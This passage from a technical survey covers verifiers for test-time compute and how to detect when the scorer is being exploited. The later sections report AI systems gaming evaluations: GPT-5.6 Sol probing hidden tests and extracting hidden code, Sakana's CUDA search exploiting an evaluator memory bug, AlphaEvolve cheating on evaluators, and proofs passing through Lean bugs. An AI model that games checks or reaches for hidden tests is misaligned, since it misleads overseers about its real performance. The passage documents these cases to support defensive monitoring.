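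Their experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from mathematics, science, medicine and logic. With a process reward model, going from no search to a beam width of four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. When they ranked paths by the generator's own confidence, accuracy was flat for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the others. The baseline was a single solution, not a set of independent solutions generated with the same compute. The gains fit the early advantage that Yu, Li and Wang found, but the widest beam tested was four, which is below the sizes at which most of the reversals appeared.

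*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports beam search results for stronger reasoning models. On AIME and the hardest part of GPQA, accuracy fell sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam was wider than two. For Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed flat or declined. The searches used no external verifier and kept the partial solutions to which the model assigned the highest probability. The results therefore show that wider search can hurt a strong model's accuracy, but they leave open whether a good process verifier would prevent this.

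*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about guidance from the generator. It analyses a search that chooses among partial solutions using probabilities estimated from sampled continuations, and applies an external reward model only to complete answers. Under the paper's assumptions, this search has a provable advantage over best-of-N. The results with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are a reason to test those assumptions before relying on them.

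None of these studies gives a strong reasoning model an external process verifier and compares wide search with independent sampling at equal compute, so it is unknown whether the reversal persists for such models. Small errors have more steps to compound in these models' long solutions, but a more capable generator may recover from a bad step that would have ruined a 7-billion-parameter model's answer.

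## Making the verifier harder to fool

The limits calculated so far assume that the verifier's error rates are fixed. Lowering those rates can raise accuracy far more than extra sampling does. On the harder of the two example problems, where 2% of sampled answers are correct, cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% raises the accuracy limit from 17% to 67%.

A new check helps only if it catches wrong answers that get past the old one. Suppose two sets of tests each accept 10% of wrong programs. If their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong programs pass both. If both sets accept the same wrong programs, 10% still pass, and running the second set only adds computing time.

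### Test inputs that separate the candidates

A language model can strengthen a set of tests by writing more of them, but it may choose unhelpful inputs or wrong expected outputs. In exercise 30, more tests with lists of whole numbers would not catch the program that converts numbers to integers. A test that expected 0 and 2 for the list 0.5, −4, 2 would be worse, because it would reject the correct program and accept the wrong one. If the same model wrote both the program and the test, one misunderstanding of the task could make both wrong.

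The method in S\* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require the model to predict outputs. It runs all the candidates on model-written inputs and groups the programs that give the same outputs. For each pair of groups, it takes one program from each and prompts a model for an input on which they should differ. It then runs both programs on that input, shows the model the real outputs and asks which program is better. Finally, it submits a random program from the group with the most wins.

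In exercise 30, the two programs that pass the original tests would give different results on the list 0.5, −4, 2. One returns 0.5 and 2, and the other returns 0 and 2. Seeing which result is right is much easier than spotting the bug in the code.

Li and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among eight programs for each LiveCodeBench problem. Each method first discarded programs that failed the problem's public tests. The table shows the accuracy of the selected programs for four generators.

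| How the system chooses | Qwen-Coder-7B | Qwen-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 42.3% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.3% | 53.8% |
| Most model-written tests passed | 42.3% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% | 55.3% |
| LLM judge comparing pairs | 42.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 68.6% | 55.7% |
| Separating inputs and a judge | 44.5% | 58.3% | 57.3% | 69.7% | 57.5% |

Separating inputs scored highest with every generator, though by as little as half a point. Li and colleagues conclude that model-written tests bring no improvement, but they base this on a published average of 53.1%, while their four results actually average 55.3%, or 1.5 points better than choosing at random. They ran each experiment only once, so differences this small could be noise.

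The whole system, which also revises programs that fail the public tests, raised o1-mini's accuracy on CodeContests from 32.7% to 48.5%. Perfect selection from the same candidates would have reached 58.2%, about ten points higher.

If every program shares a bug, no input will expose it by making their outputs differ, and if the task description is ambiguous, the judge may prefer the wrong output. Comparing every pair of groups also takes a lot of computation, since ten groups require 45 comparisons.

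*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the model from this stage. It finds inputs by fuzzing, which automatically and repeatedly alters inputs to reach parts of a program that earlier inputs did not run. The system needs no existing tests and makes no model calls to select a program. The paper reports results that match or beat those of other selection methods, using a fraction of the time and tokens. But with neither tests nor a judge, the system can only compare how the programs behave, so a mistake that most of them share may be as hard to detect as it is in a majority vote.

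### Tests combined with a learned judge

Tests and learned judges tend to fail in different ways, so they are good candidates to combine. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied this with a 32-billion-parameter software agent on SWE-bench Verified. They sampled 26 attempts per issue and trained two verifiers to choose among them.

The first verifier runs the project's existing tests and keeps only the patches that pass the most. A separate testing agent then looks at the project and writes a script of ten new tests, and the verifier picks the remaining patch that passes the most of these. The second verifier is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the agent's whole working record and the final patch without running any code. It is asked whether the attempt succeeded, and its score is the probability it gives to "yes" as opposed to "no".

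| How the system chooses | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Either verifier alone | about 42–43% |
| Both verifiers | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection from 26 attempts | 64.4% |

Each verifier alone gained a little over a quarter of the 30 points available, and the two together gained more than half. The tests often failed to separate right patches from wrong ones, because both passed the same number of tests. The judge separated them better, but sometimes responded to style or to the agent's stated thoughts instead of the patch. Each verifier can correct some of the other's errors, because a persuasive explanation doesn't affect test results and the judge can detect bugs that the tests miss.

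The combination requires training a testing agent and a judge, then running both for every issue. Jain and colleagues found that extra runs of the testing agent could improve results with less compute than extra attempts at the fix. They judged patches by SWE-bench's own tests, so their figures probably count some wrong patches as successes. CodeMonkeys, which Ehrlich and colleagues built for the same benchmark, also relies on model-written tests. Li and colleagues report that a model writes these tests over several rounds.

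### When asking more judges helps

Where nothing can be run, a common remedy for an unreliable LLM judge is to ask several times, or ask several judges, and accept an answer if a majority approves. Iyengar proves when this backfires. Let T_k be the share of correct answers that a majority of *k* calls accepts, and F_k the share of wrong answers. With unlimited draws, *k* calls lower the accuracy limit on a problem, compared with one call, exactly when

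F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

Extra calls are therefore harmful if they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers. More false positives don't necessarily lower the limit. For example, it would go up if nine calls raised the acceptance rate from 40% to 44% for wrong answers and from 60% to 90% for correct ones.

Taking a majority vote over several verifier calls makes an error less likely if only a minority of calls make it, but more likely if most do. An answer that 60% of calls accept has a 73% chance of being accepted by a majority of nine calls, while one that 40% accept has a 27% chance.

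Iyengar measured the effect on MATH-500 by sending each call to one of eight LLM judges at random. The middle column below shows what nine calls would achieve if every call had the same error rates and erred independently.

| | One call | Nine calls, if independent | Nine calls, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 93.1% | almost 100% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 51.7% | 53.4% |
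| Precision over all answers | 86.7% | 87.2% | 86.4% |

Nine calls multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.052 for wrong answers and by only 1.026 for correct ones, so precision fell slightly. The limit fell on 61% of the problems, but its average barely changed, and the accuracy of the selected answers changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

The judges often failed on the same answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so requiring at least six approvals would still give a false-positive rate of about 33%.

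On GPQA, by contrast, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. The limit rose on 86% of the questions. The gain in selected accuracy grew with the number of candidates, as the damage from false positives does. It was 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

Both benchmarks used the same judges, so a designer can't assume a panel that helps on one task will help on another. The designer can find out with little effort by running a pilot that records every ruling and comparing the two ratios in the condition.

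### Weighting weak verifiers

A majority vote gives accurate and inaccurate verifiers equal weight. Suppose three verifiers make independent errors. Verifier A accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while B and C each accept 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If B and C accept an answer that A rejects, the majority accepts it, even though this pattern of verdicts is four times as common among wrong answers as among correct ones. If only A accepts an answer, the majority rejects it, even though this pattern is four times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. A weighted score can give A's verdict enough weight to decide the result in both cases.

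The judges in Iyengar's experiments come from Weaver, a 2025 project in which Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined weak verifiers into an aggregate score. Its public data include verdicts from the eight LLM judges and scores from 19 reward models. Iyengar tested the aggregate score by submitting the highest-scoring candidate.

| How the system chooses | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate among those the judges accept | about 81% | 46–49% (one judge call) |
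| Highest Weaver score | 86–93% | about 43% |

On MATH-500, where more votes from the same judges hadn't helped, the aggregate score added 5 to 12 points. On GPQA, it did worse than a single call to a random judge. The two rows differ in both how they select answers and what they score, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. The GPQA result may have occurred because wrong answers received many of the very highest scores, which harms best-of-N more than it harms a random choice among accepted answers.

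A combination of verifiers will also miss some errors, because no sensible weighting will reject a wrong answer that nearly every judge and reward model accepts.

### Thorough checking with larger pools

The strongest evidence that better checking can keep up with larger pools comes from Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. They used one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as both generator and judge, and spent most of their computation on judging. For each question, the system:

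1. generated 200 candidates;
2. checked each candidate up to 50 times, each time rewriting it as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looking for errors;
3. averaged the verdicts into a score and selected the highest;
4. if the leading candidates had nearly equal scores but different answers, compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair, by finding where they diverged and deciding which was right at that point.

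The table shows how many questions each method got right. The last column is the number of questions with at least one correct final answer among the 200.

| Benchmark | One answer | Majority voting | Thorough checking | Correct answer in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
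| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

On one AIME problem, the system used its checks to find the correct answer, 601, which voting would have missed. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave 601. That solution scored 0.98 on the checks, while the next-best answer scored 0.76 and the most common one 0.36, so the system submitted 601.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how selection changes with the size of the pool. They took questions with at least one correct candidate, left out those that voting already got right, and kept the number of checks per candidate fixed. The judge chose correctly more often as the pool grew, even though a larger pool gave it more wrong answers to reject. Zhao and colleagues call this implicit scaling and explain it by differences in quality among correct solutions. Some reach the right answer but skip a step or make a harmless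 slip, which makes them hard to tell from wrong ones. A larger pool is more likely to contain a rigorous solution that passes nearly every check. The crude verifier in the earlier example improves with larger pools for a similar reason, because only correct answers get its top marks.

### How the checking improved

Comparing the leading candidates with each other raised the number of MATH questions the system got right from 457, three fewer than majority voting, to 467. The top three MATH candidates had an average score of nearly 90%, so scores alone could hardly separate them. Comparing solutions helps the judge find errors, which probably lie where the solutions disagree.

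Rewriting had a smaller effect on MATH. The false-positive rate was 17% with rewriting and 18% without, while the share of correct answers rejected was 14% and 16%. On AIME, rewriting lowered the false-positive rate from 12% to 7% and wrong rejections from 11% to 7%, but the AIME test covered only 120 answers to six questions. (Zhao and colleagues use "false positive" for a correct answer that the judge rejects, the reverse of the usual meaning here.)

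Taking more rulings from the same judge did not always improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues collected hard pairs of right and wrong answers from their experiments and tested other models on them. Taking the majority of five rulings lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying the right answer from 43% to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It raised o1-preview's accuracy from 85% to 92%. As in Iyengar's results, voting amplified the judge's existing tendency to be right or wrong, but here all the votes came from a single judge.

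### Whether this removes the limit

These results show that selected accuracy can keep rising after voting has levelled off. They are compatible with the limits calculated earlier, which hold for a fixed verifier. On the problem with one correct solution in 200, a random choice among the answers accepted by a pass-or-fail verifier would have been correct only about 6% of the time, assuming the 7% error rates measured on other AIME problems. Zhao and colleagues avoided that limit by selecting the answer with the highest average score, so the relevant limit depends on the very top of the score range. The formulas also don't cover the pairwise comparisons, in which a candidate's result depends on the rest of the pool.

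Selected accuracy also remained below coverage. On LiveBench Reasoning, the system missed 40 of the 137 questions for which the pool contained a correct answer. Part of this gap is less meaningful because one group of puzzles asks for three yes-or-no answers. These puzzles have only eight possible responses, so 200 blind guesses would almost certainly include the right one. But the system also missed 28 MATH questions and 29 LiveBench Math questions that had a correct answer in the pool. On the olympiad questions within LiveBench Math, it did slightly worse than voting, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a question format that does not suit their method.

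Accuracy was still rising at 200 candidates, but given the proofs by Dorner and colleagues, it may not keep rising up to 20,000. A wrong solution that passes 49 of 50 checks might be too rare to appear among 200 candidates but common enough to matter in a much larger pool.

The method costs roughly $650 per AIME question at the prices of the time, because checking 200 candidates 50 times each produces about 130 million tokens. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks lowers the cost to about $200. Using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, for the checks lowers it to $12, but that version got 456 MATH questions right, four fewer than majority voting. On AIME it still got seven questions right, compared with four for voting. Each accuracy figure comes from a single run, so the AIME results in particular are uncertain.

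Current models are cheaper and better at checking than Gemini 1.5 Pro was, so both the costs and the error rates are out of date. The method's mechanism will probably stay relevant for longer than the figures. It uses extra computation to rewrite and compare solutions, which can reveal errors that repeatedly asking for a verdict would miss.

### Running code to check the working

A language model that checks arithmetic by reading it can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) uses a program for this check instead. For each candidate solution, a small model writes code that repeats the calculations, and the system rejects the candidate if the results don't match. A reward model or LLM judge then scores the remaining candidates, and the system adds up the scores of those that share a final answer.

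The experiments on MATH-500 used only small models, trained on examples of verification from larger ones. Llama-3.2-1B with 64 candidates was more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B with a single answer. Adding the code check to a 1-billion-parameter judge also worked better than switching to an 8-billion-parameter judge. The code check helped less as the judge grew, as expected if larger models make fewer arithmetic errors.

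The benefit was clearest in algebra, number theory and counting, and on problems of medium difficulty. Results got worse in geometry and on the hardest level. A code check can confirm a calculation without showing that it was the right one. In the coat example, code that followed the false solution would confirm that 20% of £80 is £16 and that £80 plus £16 is £96, so the wrong answer would pass.

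The check can also reject correct solutions when the small model writes faulty code, and no later stage can recover them. Kang and colleagues prove that a filter improves best-of-N if it makes the verifier better at rejecting wrong answers, but their proof assumes that the treatment of correct answers doesn't change. A filter that also rejects correct answers can lower the limit, as the extra judgments on olympiad proofs did.

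Writing the code for the check took about 610 tokens per candidate, compared with 570 for the solution and 4,430 for a written judgment. The check therefore adds about 12% to the text generated when the judge writes out its reasoning, and about 100% when a reward model outputs only scores.

### Reading the candidates together

Pairwise comparison uses information that a verifier misses when it scores each candidate separately, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 2,016 for 64 candidates. A tournament can reduce the number of comparisons. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) describes one used in an existing method called LLM-as-a-Verifier. The tournament compares each candidate with two neighbours in a random circle, picks a few leaders, and compares the others only with those leaders. With two leaders, 64 candidates need 189 comparisons.

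*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network as a verifier to score the whole pool of candidates in one step. The network takes in the generator's internal activations for every candidate's final answer and learns from labeled examples to predict the chance that each candidate is correct, given all the others. It can therefore use agreement between candidates, as a vote does, and still rank a minority answer first when the activations support it.

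The tests used math problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model generating the candidates. On AMC12, an American school competition, best-of-N with 64 candidates reached 58.7% with the new verifier and 55.2% with the best verifier that scored candidates separately, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. A version that saw only one candidate at a time did no better than a simpler network, so the gain came from reading the candidates together rather than from the network's design.

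The verifier also produced more realistic probabilities, which makes it easier to decide when to stop generating. A second version reads provisional answers while the candidates are still being written and stops once any answer has a high enough predicted chance of being correct. On MATH, this version matched the highest accuracy of the verifiers that scored each candidate separately, with less than half as many tokens.

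The verifier took 0.006 seconds to judge 16 candidates, while a language model that reads the solutions and writes out its choice took about 130 seconds. However, the verifier's advantage in accuracy was consistent only with about 16 or more candidates. It also needs the generator's activations, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide, and Kim and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. If most candidates make the same mistake, their agreement could mislead this verifier too, although it can learn from its training data how much weight to give agreement.

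### Using criticism to write new candidates

Tomihari and Ichikawa use a judge's explanations of its verdicts to add candidates. Their system checks each candidate against a list of requirements and picks a winner. If no candidate scores well, or too many requirements remain unresolved, it writes repaired versions of the winner and the runner-up, and a third solution that takes a new approach. The same judge then chooses among the original winner and any new programs that compile and pass the public tests.

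This can succeed even when every original candidate is wrong, whereas selection alone cannot. For 117 of the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, none of the five candidates from Gemma 4 31B was correct. The system solved 18 of those, but it also submitted a wrong program for 18 problems that had a correct one in the original pool, so its final accuracy equaled the original coverage, 88.9%. Selection by LLM-as-a-Verifier alone reached 87.6%. With Qwen3-32B, the system solved 7 of the 215 problems that had no correct candidate and submitted a wrong program for 8 that had one.

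Across two models and eight benchmarks, the method beat LLM-as-a-Verifier in nine of 16 cases, tied in four and did worse in three. Most of the differences were small, and Tomihari and Ichikawa don't claim statistical significance.

Repair also creates a risk that independent sampling doesn't, because the generator revises its answer to remove the faults the judge found, and the same judge then scores the result. A repair that removes only the visible signs of an error would score better without being correct. The public tests give some independent protection for code, but the mathematics and science questions had only format and completeness checks. Using a different verifier for the second choice would reduce this risk if its errors differ from the first verifier's.

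### Training on the answers that fool the verifier

A designer who can retrain the verifier can target its errors directly. Adversarial training of a reward model means searching for answers it overrates, labeling them as bad, and retraining the model with them included. The most useful answers to label are the highest-scoring ones in a large pool, as when tuning best-of-N.

Suppose one round of this training removes nine tenths of the overrated answers in the earlier example, reducing them from one draw in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

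| Candidates drawn | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 37% |

The improvement is large at any given pool size, but the decline returns once the pool is about ten times as large. Each further round that worked equally well would let the pool grow by another factor of ten before the decline returned. The nine-tenths figure is an assumption, and later rounds may achieve less because the remaining errors are rarer and harder to recognize.

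Labeling takes most of the effort. The answers that need labels already look right to the reward model, so a person or a stronger check has to find their errors. If another model supplies the labels, the reward model may also learn that model's errors. V and colleagues warn of a related problem, that verifiers trained on other models' critiques can learn to reward superficial features that happen to go with correct answers.

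Retraining may also create new errors while removing old ones. If the overrated answers in the training data are mostly long, for example, the reward model might learn to penalize length and reject long correct solutions. The designer should therefore test the retrained verifier on problems not used in the search, and reset any pass mark, because retraining changes the scale of the scores.

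## Detecting exploitation in a running system

Once a system is running, nobody knows in advance which of its answers are correct. The acceptance rate and the scores of the selected answers go up both when the generator improves and when it produces more wrong answers that the verifier overrates, so telling the two apart requires information from outside the verifier.

### A monitoring procedure

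A pilot uses a stricter check to label answers before deployment. Monitoring applies such a check to live answers:

1. Keep at least one check out of selection. It could be a hidden set of tests, a second proof checker or an expert reader, provided it has no influence on which answers the system submits.
2. At regular intervals, pick accepted answers at random and audit them with that check.
3. Store every candidate, and compare the audited precision of small and large pools.
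4. Separately, audit the answers most likely to be wrong. These include late acceptances (which come mostly from hard problems), extreme scores, unfamiliar answers, answers on which verifiers disagree, and results that seem too good to be true.

A random audit estimates the overall error rate, while an audit targeted at answers accepted after many rejections finds errors faster. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 answers, 50 of them after many rejections. Half of those 50 are wrong, as are 1% of the other 950, so the overall error rate is about 3.5%. A random audit of 60 answers would find two errors on average and have a 12% chance of finding none. Auditing the 50 targeted answers would find about 25 errors, but their 50% error rate would greatly overstate the rate for the whole system. To combine the two audits, the designer weights each group's error rate by its share of the accepted answers.

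### What 60 clean audits show

If a share *q* of accepted answers is wrong, *n* random audits find no errors with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence after a clean audit:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a team audits 60 accepted answers and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 4.9%, so about one accepted answer in 20 could still be wrong. When there are no errors, dividing 3 by the number of audits gives nearly the same figure. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 audits with no errors. A single error among the 60 raises it to 7.7%.

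These figures assume that the audit never misses an error. If it catches only 80% of wrong answers, the limit after 60 clean audits is 6.1% instead of 4.9%. As with a pilot, the count has to start again whenever the generator changes.

Comparing pool sizes takes more work. If 5% of submitted answers are wrong with ten candidates and 10% with a hundred, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 430 audits at each size. A designer who has stored the candidates needs fewer audits, because they can work out which answer the system would have submitted from the first ten and audit only the problems where it differs from the answer chosen from all hundred. If the two answers differ on a fifth of problems, a five-point fall in overall accuracy is a 25-point fall among those problems, which takes far fewer audits to detect.

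Precision can fall with a larger pool even when the verifier isn't being exploited, because a pass-or-fail system then also submits answers to harder problems, where more accepted answers are wrong. On a problem that both pool sizes answer, independent draws and a fixed pass-or-fail verifier give the same precision. A fall on those problems suggests that the highest scores are misleading or that later candidates are adapting to feedback.

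### Why a reserved check loses value

Suppose 80 of 100 accepted answers are correct, and a check reserved for monitoring passes all of those and two of the 20 wrong ones. Its 82% pass rate is close to the true precision. If the designer then makes the system reject anything that fails this check, precision rises to 98%, which may be worthwhile. But every submitted answer will now pass the check, even if the generator gets worse, so the designer needs a new check for monitoring.

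A check can also become less reliable even when it is used only to guide design choices. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, audits 60 answers from each and keeps the prompt with the best result. If all 20 prompts have a true precision of 90%, the best result will average more than 96% through luck alone. Auditing fresh answers from the winning prompt gives an unbiased estimate of its precision.

An agent that can submit work repeatedly may learn about a hidden check directly. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do, saw this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose intermediate submissions on one task contained code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. A check that is kept out of selection therefore also needs its files and detailed results kept out of the agent's reach. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this separation to study code optimization,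 giving the agents a substitute score that takes little compute while the researchers hold back the real tasks.

### Programs that only looked faster

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which searched for faster programs to run on graphics processors (GPUs). Language models altered earlier programs, and the search built on the best results. The evaluation code was supposed to check that each program's output was correct and measure its running time. Sakana AI claimed that the resulting programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

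Outside analysts could not reproduce the speeds that Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system's search had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let programs avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the company, describes similar problems with KernelBench, a public benchmark of GPU programs. The team's search produced an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 tasks, but only 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with loopholes. Some programs had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The team built a new test harness that runs each program with several input settings and starting states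 and measures its speed in more than one way.

Some of KernelBench's loopholes can be exploited without tampering. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that random inputs cannot test certain tasks. One task applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, and then averages them. The average of *n* such shares is always 1/*n*, so a program can pass by ignoring its input and returning that constant. Another task subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If all random inputs lie between 0 and 1, the right answer is always zero.

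Other loopholes are in the evaluation code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes programs that pass without doing anything, because the evaluator reads their output from memory where the reference program left the correct result. The lab, which maintains the benchmark, reports that after it fixed the known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect.

### Loopholes in mathematical search

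In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, to 67 mathematical problems. The system usually evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, such as a dense packing of shapes. An evaluator, typically written by the user, ran each program and scored the best object the program found.

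Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. This sometimes happened when the evaluator checked only a limited number of points for a condition that must hold everywhere. For example, an evaluator that checks only whole numbers would accept *x*² − *x* + 0.2 as positive everywhere, although it equals −0.05 at *x* = 0.5. It also happened when evaluators relied on cheap language models, because the search could exploit their unreliable answers.

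A stricter evaluator can close the first loophole by accounting for how far the function could fall between the checked points. If the slope is never steeper than *L* and the points are *h* apart, the function can dip at most *Lh*/2 below its value at the nearest point, so the evaluator can require every checked value to be at least *Lh*/2. In the example, the slope between 0 and 1 is at most 1, so the minimum is 0.5 and the function fails with a value of 0.2.

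Looking at the results can also reveal a loophole. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another AlphaEvolve study, reports that the system's visual displays made it feasible to spot perfect scores that came from weak tests or a faulty scoring function.

A slower check after the search can be much more exact than the one used during it. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a lower upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent, which measures how fast the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices must grow with their size. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so an error could have made the bound look lower than it was. The researchers then converted the final solution to fractions and redid the calculation exactly,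 replacing each logarithm with a fraction chosen so that it could not make the bound too low. Georgiev and colleagues similarly compared formulas for some of their constructions with the sizes they had computed, and in one case obtained a full proof in Lean.

### Proofs that passed for the wrong reason

Errors can get past even a proof checker such as Lean because of flaws in the software around it, the checking program itself or the statement to be proved.

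The first route involved Lean's placeholder "sorry", which marks a missing piece of a proof and normally triggers a warning that the proof is incomplete. In versions before 4.20.0, a search command called "apply?" could leave such a gap without the warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, relied on this bug.

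*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a model-generated proof that compiled and passed a text search for the word "sorry" despite a hidden gap. The gap appeared when the researchers asked Lean to list every assumption behind the proof. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend listing the assumptions routinely. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, also found that their search interface had accepted invalid proofs. They corrected the fault and now export each proof and check it separately in Lean.

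A more serious case involved the kernel, the small program at Lean's core that checks each step. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof, produced with AI assistance, had no missing steps, but it relied on the kernel failing to make a check. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

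The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the kernel bug could also defeat the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. Ordinary proofs were at little risk, since triggering the bug required a program that sent definitions straight to the kernel.

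In August, the developers fixed more kernel bugs. Lean's notes on that release describe three invalid proofs. Nanoda also accepted one of them, but it rejected the other two, which an OpenAI agent had built using a different bug. Disagreement between checkers is therefore a good reason to investigate, but agreement doesn't guarantee that a proof is valid.

Adding more checkers doesn't help if the formal statement is wrong. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for Lean, described the shortest period of a sequence by assuming that no smaller number was a period. But every sequence repeats after zero steps, so the assumption could never hold. Since anything follows from an impossible assumption, the problem had a trivial proof.

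Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults by running automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 were mechanically confirmed, for example by a counterexample to the statement. They released their checking tools and corrected versions of the problems. The faults can also lower a model's score, because no model can prove a false statement.

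### One set of attempts, three results

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model can distort a measurement by exploiting the scorer. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

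| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although every row uses the same attempts by the model. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. For instance, discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also doubted that the model was far ahead of its rivals, partly because its results on other benchmarks did not show such a lead.

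In this example, the model fooled the scorer through its behaviour within each attempt. METR did not compare pool sizes, so the example does not show the effect of larger sample pools. Prompts and task instructions may also have affected how often the model cheated.

### Three kinds of exploitation

Accidental false positives are ordinary mistakes that the verifier misses, such as the integer conversion in exercise 30. *Hard2Verify* (2025) describes a model that made a general claim in an olympiad mathematics problem but proved it for only one input. An LLM judge accepted the step, while human annotators noticed the gap. Independent sampling produces more of these errors as the pool grows, but their share of the candidates stays the same.

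When a search builds on its highest-scoring candidates, the share of them that exploit a loophole can grow. Suppose one program in 1,000 happens to use a loophole, and each round of selection doubles the odds that a program uses it. After ten rounds, about half of the programs do. AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer both search this way, so a loophole can spread in either system without any model planning to use it.

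An agent cheats deliberately when it tampers with the scorer or obtains information it should not have, for example by editing a test file or replacing the function that measures running time. The final answer may look normal, but the record of the agent's actions often contains the evidence. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) identifies nine ways models wrote Lean code that compiled but was not a legitimate proof. Its developers detect these by comparing the structure of the submitted code with that of the original problem.

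It is not always clear whether a flawed answer is an accident, a product of the search or a deliberate shortcut. A GPU program that calculates with less precision than the task requires could be any of these. Faulty tasks make the cause harder to identify. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested coding agents on programming problems where cheating was easy. Nine of the problems had ambiguous tests, for instance because they required one particular output when several were valid. Some of these were very difficult to pass without cheating, and *EvilGenie* reports much more cheating on them. An auditor who finds a suspicious answer should therefore check the task before blaming the agent.

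The table gives a judgement, based on how each kind of error arises, of where each signal is most useful.

| Signal | Accidental false positives | Errors found by optimization | Deliberate cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Good, and gives a rate | Good if the check differs from the scorer | Good if the agent cannot reach the check |
| Late acceptance | Good with pass-or-fail verifiers | Weak, since real progress also comes late | Weak |
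| Extreme score | Good with best-of-N | Good | Misses a cheat that only aims to pass |
| Verifier disagreement | Good if the verifiers' errors differ | Good if only one guides the search | Good if the agent fools only one |
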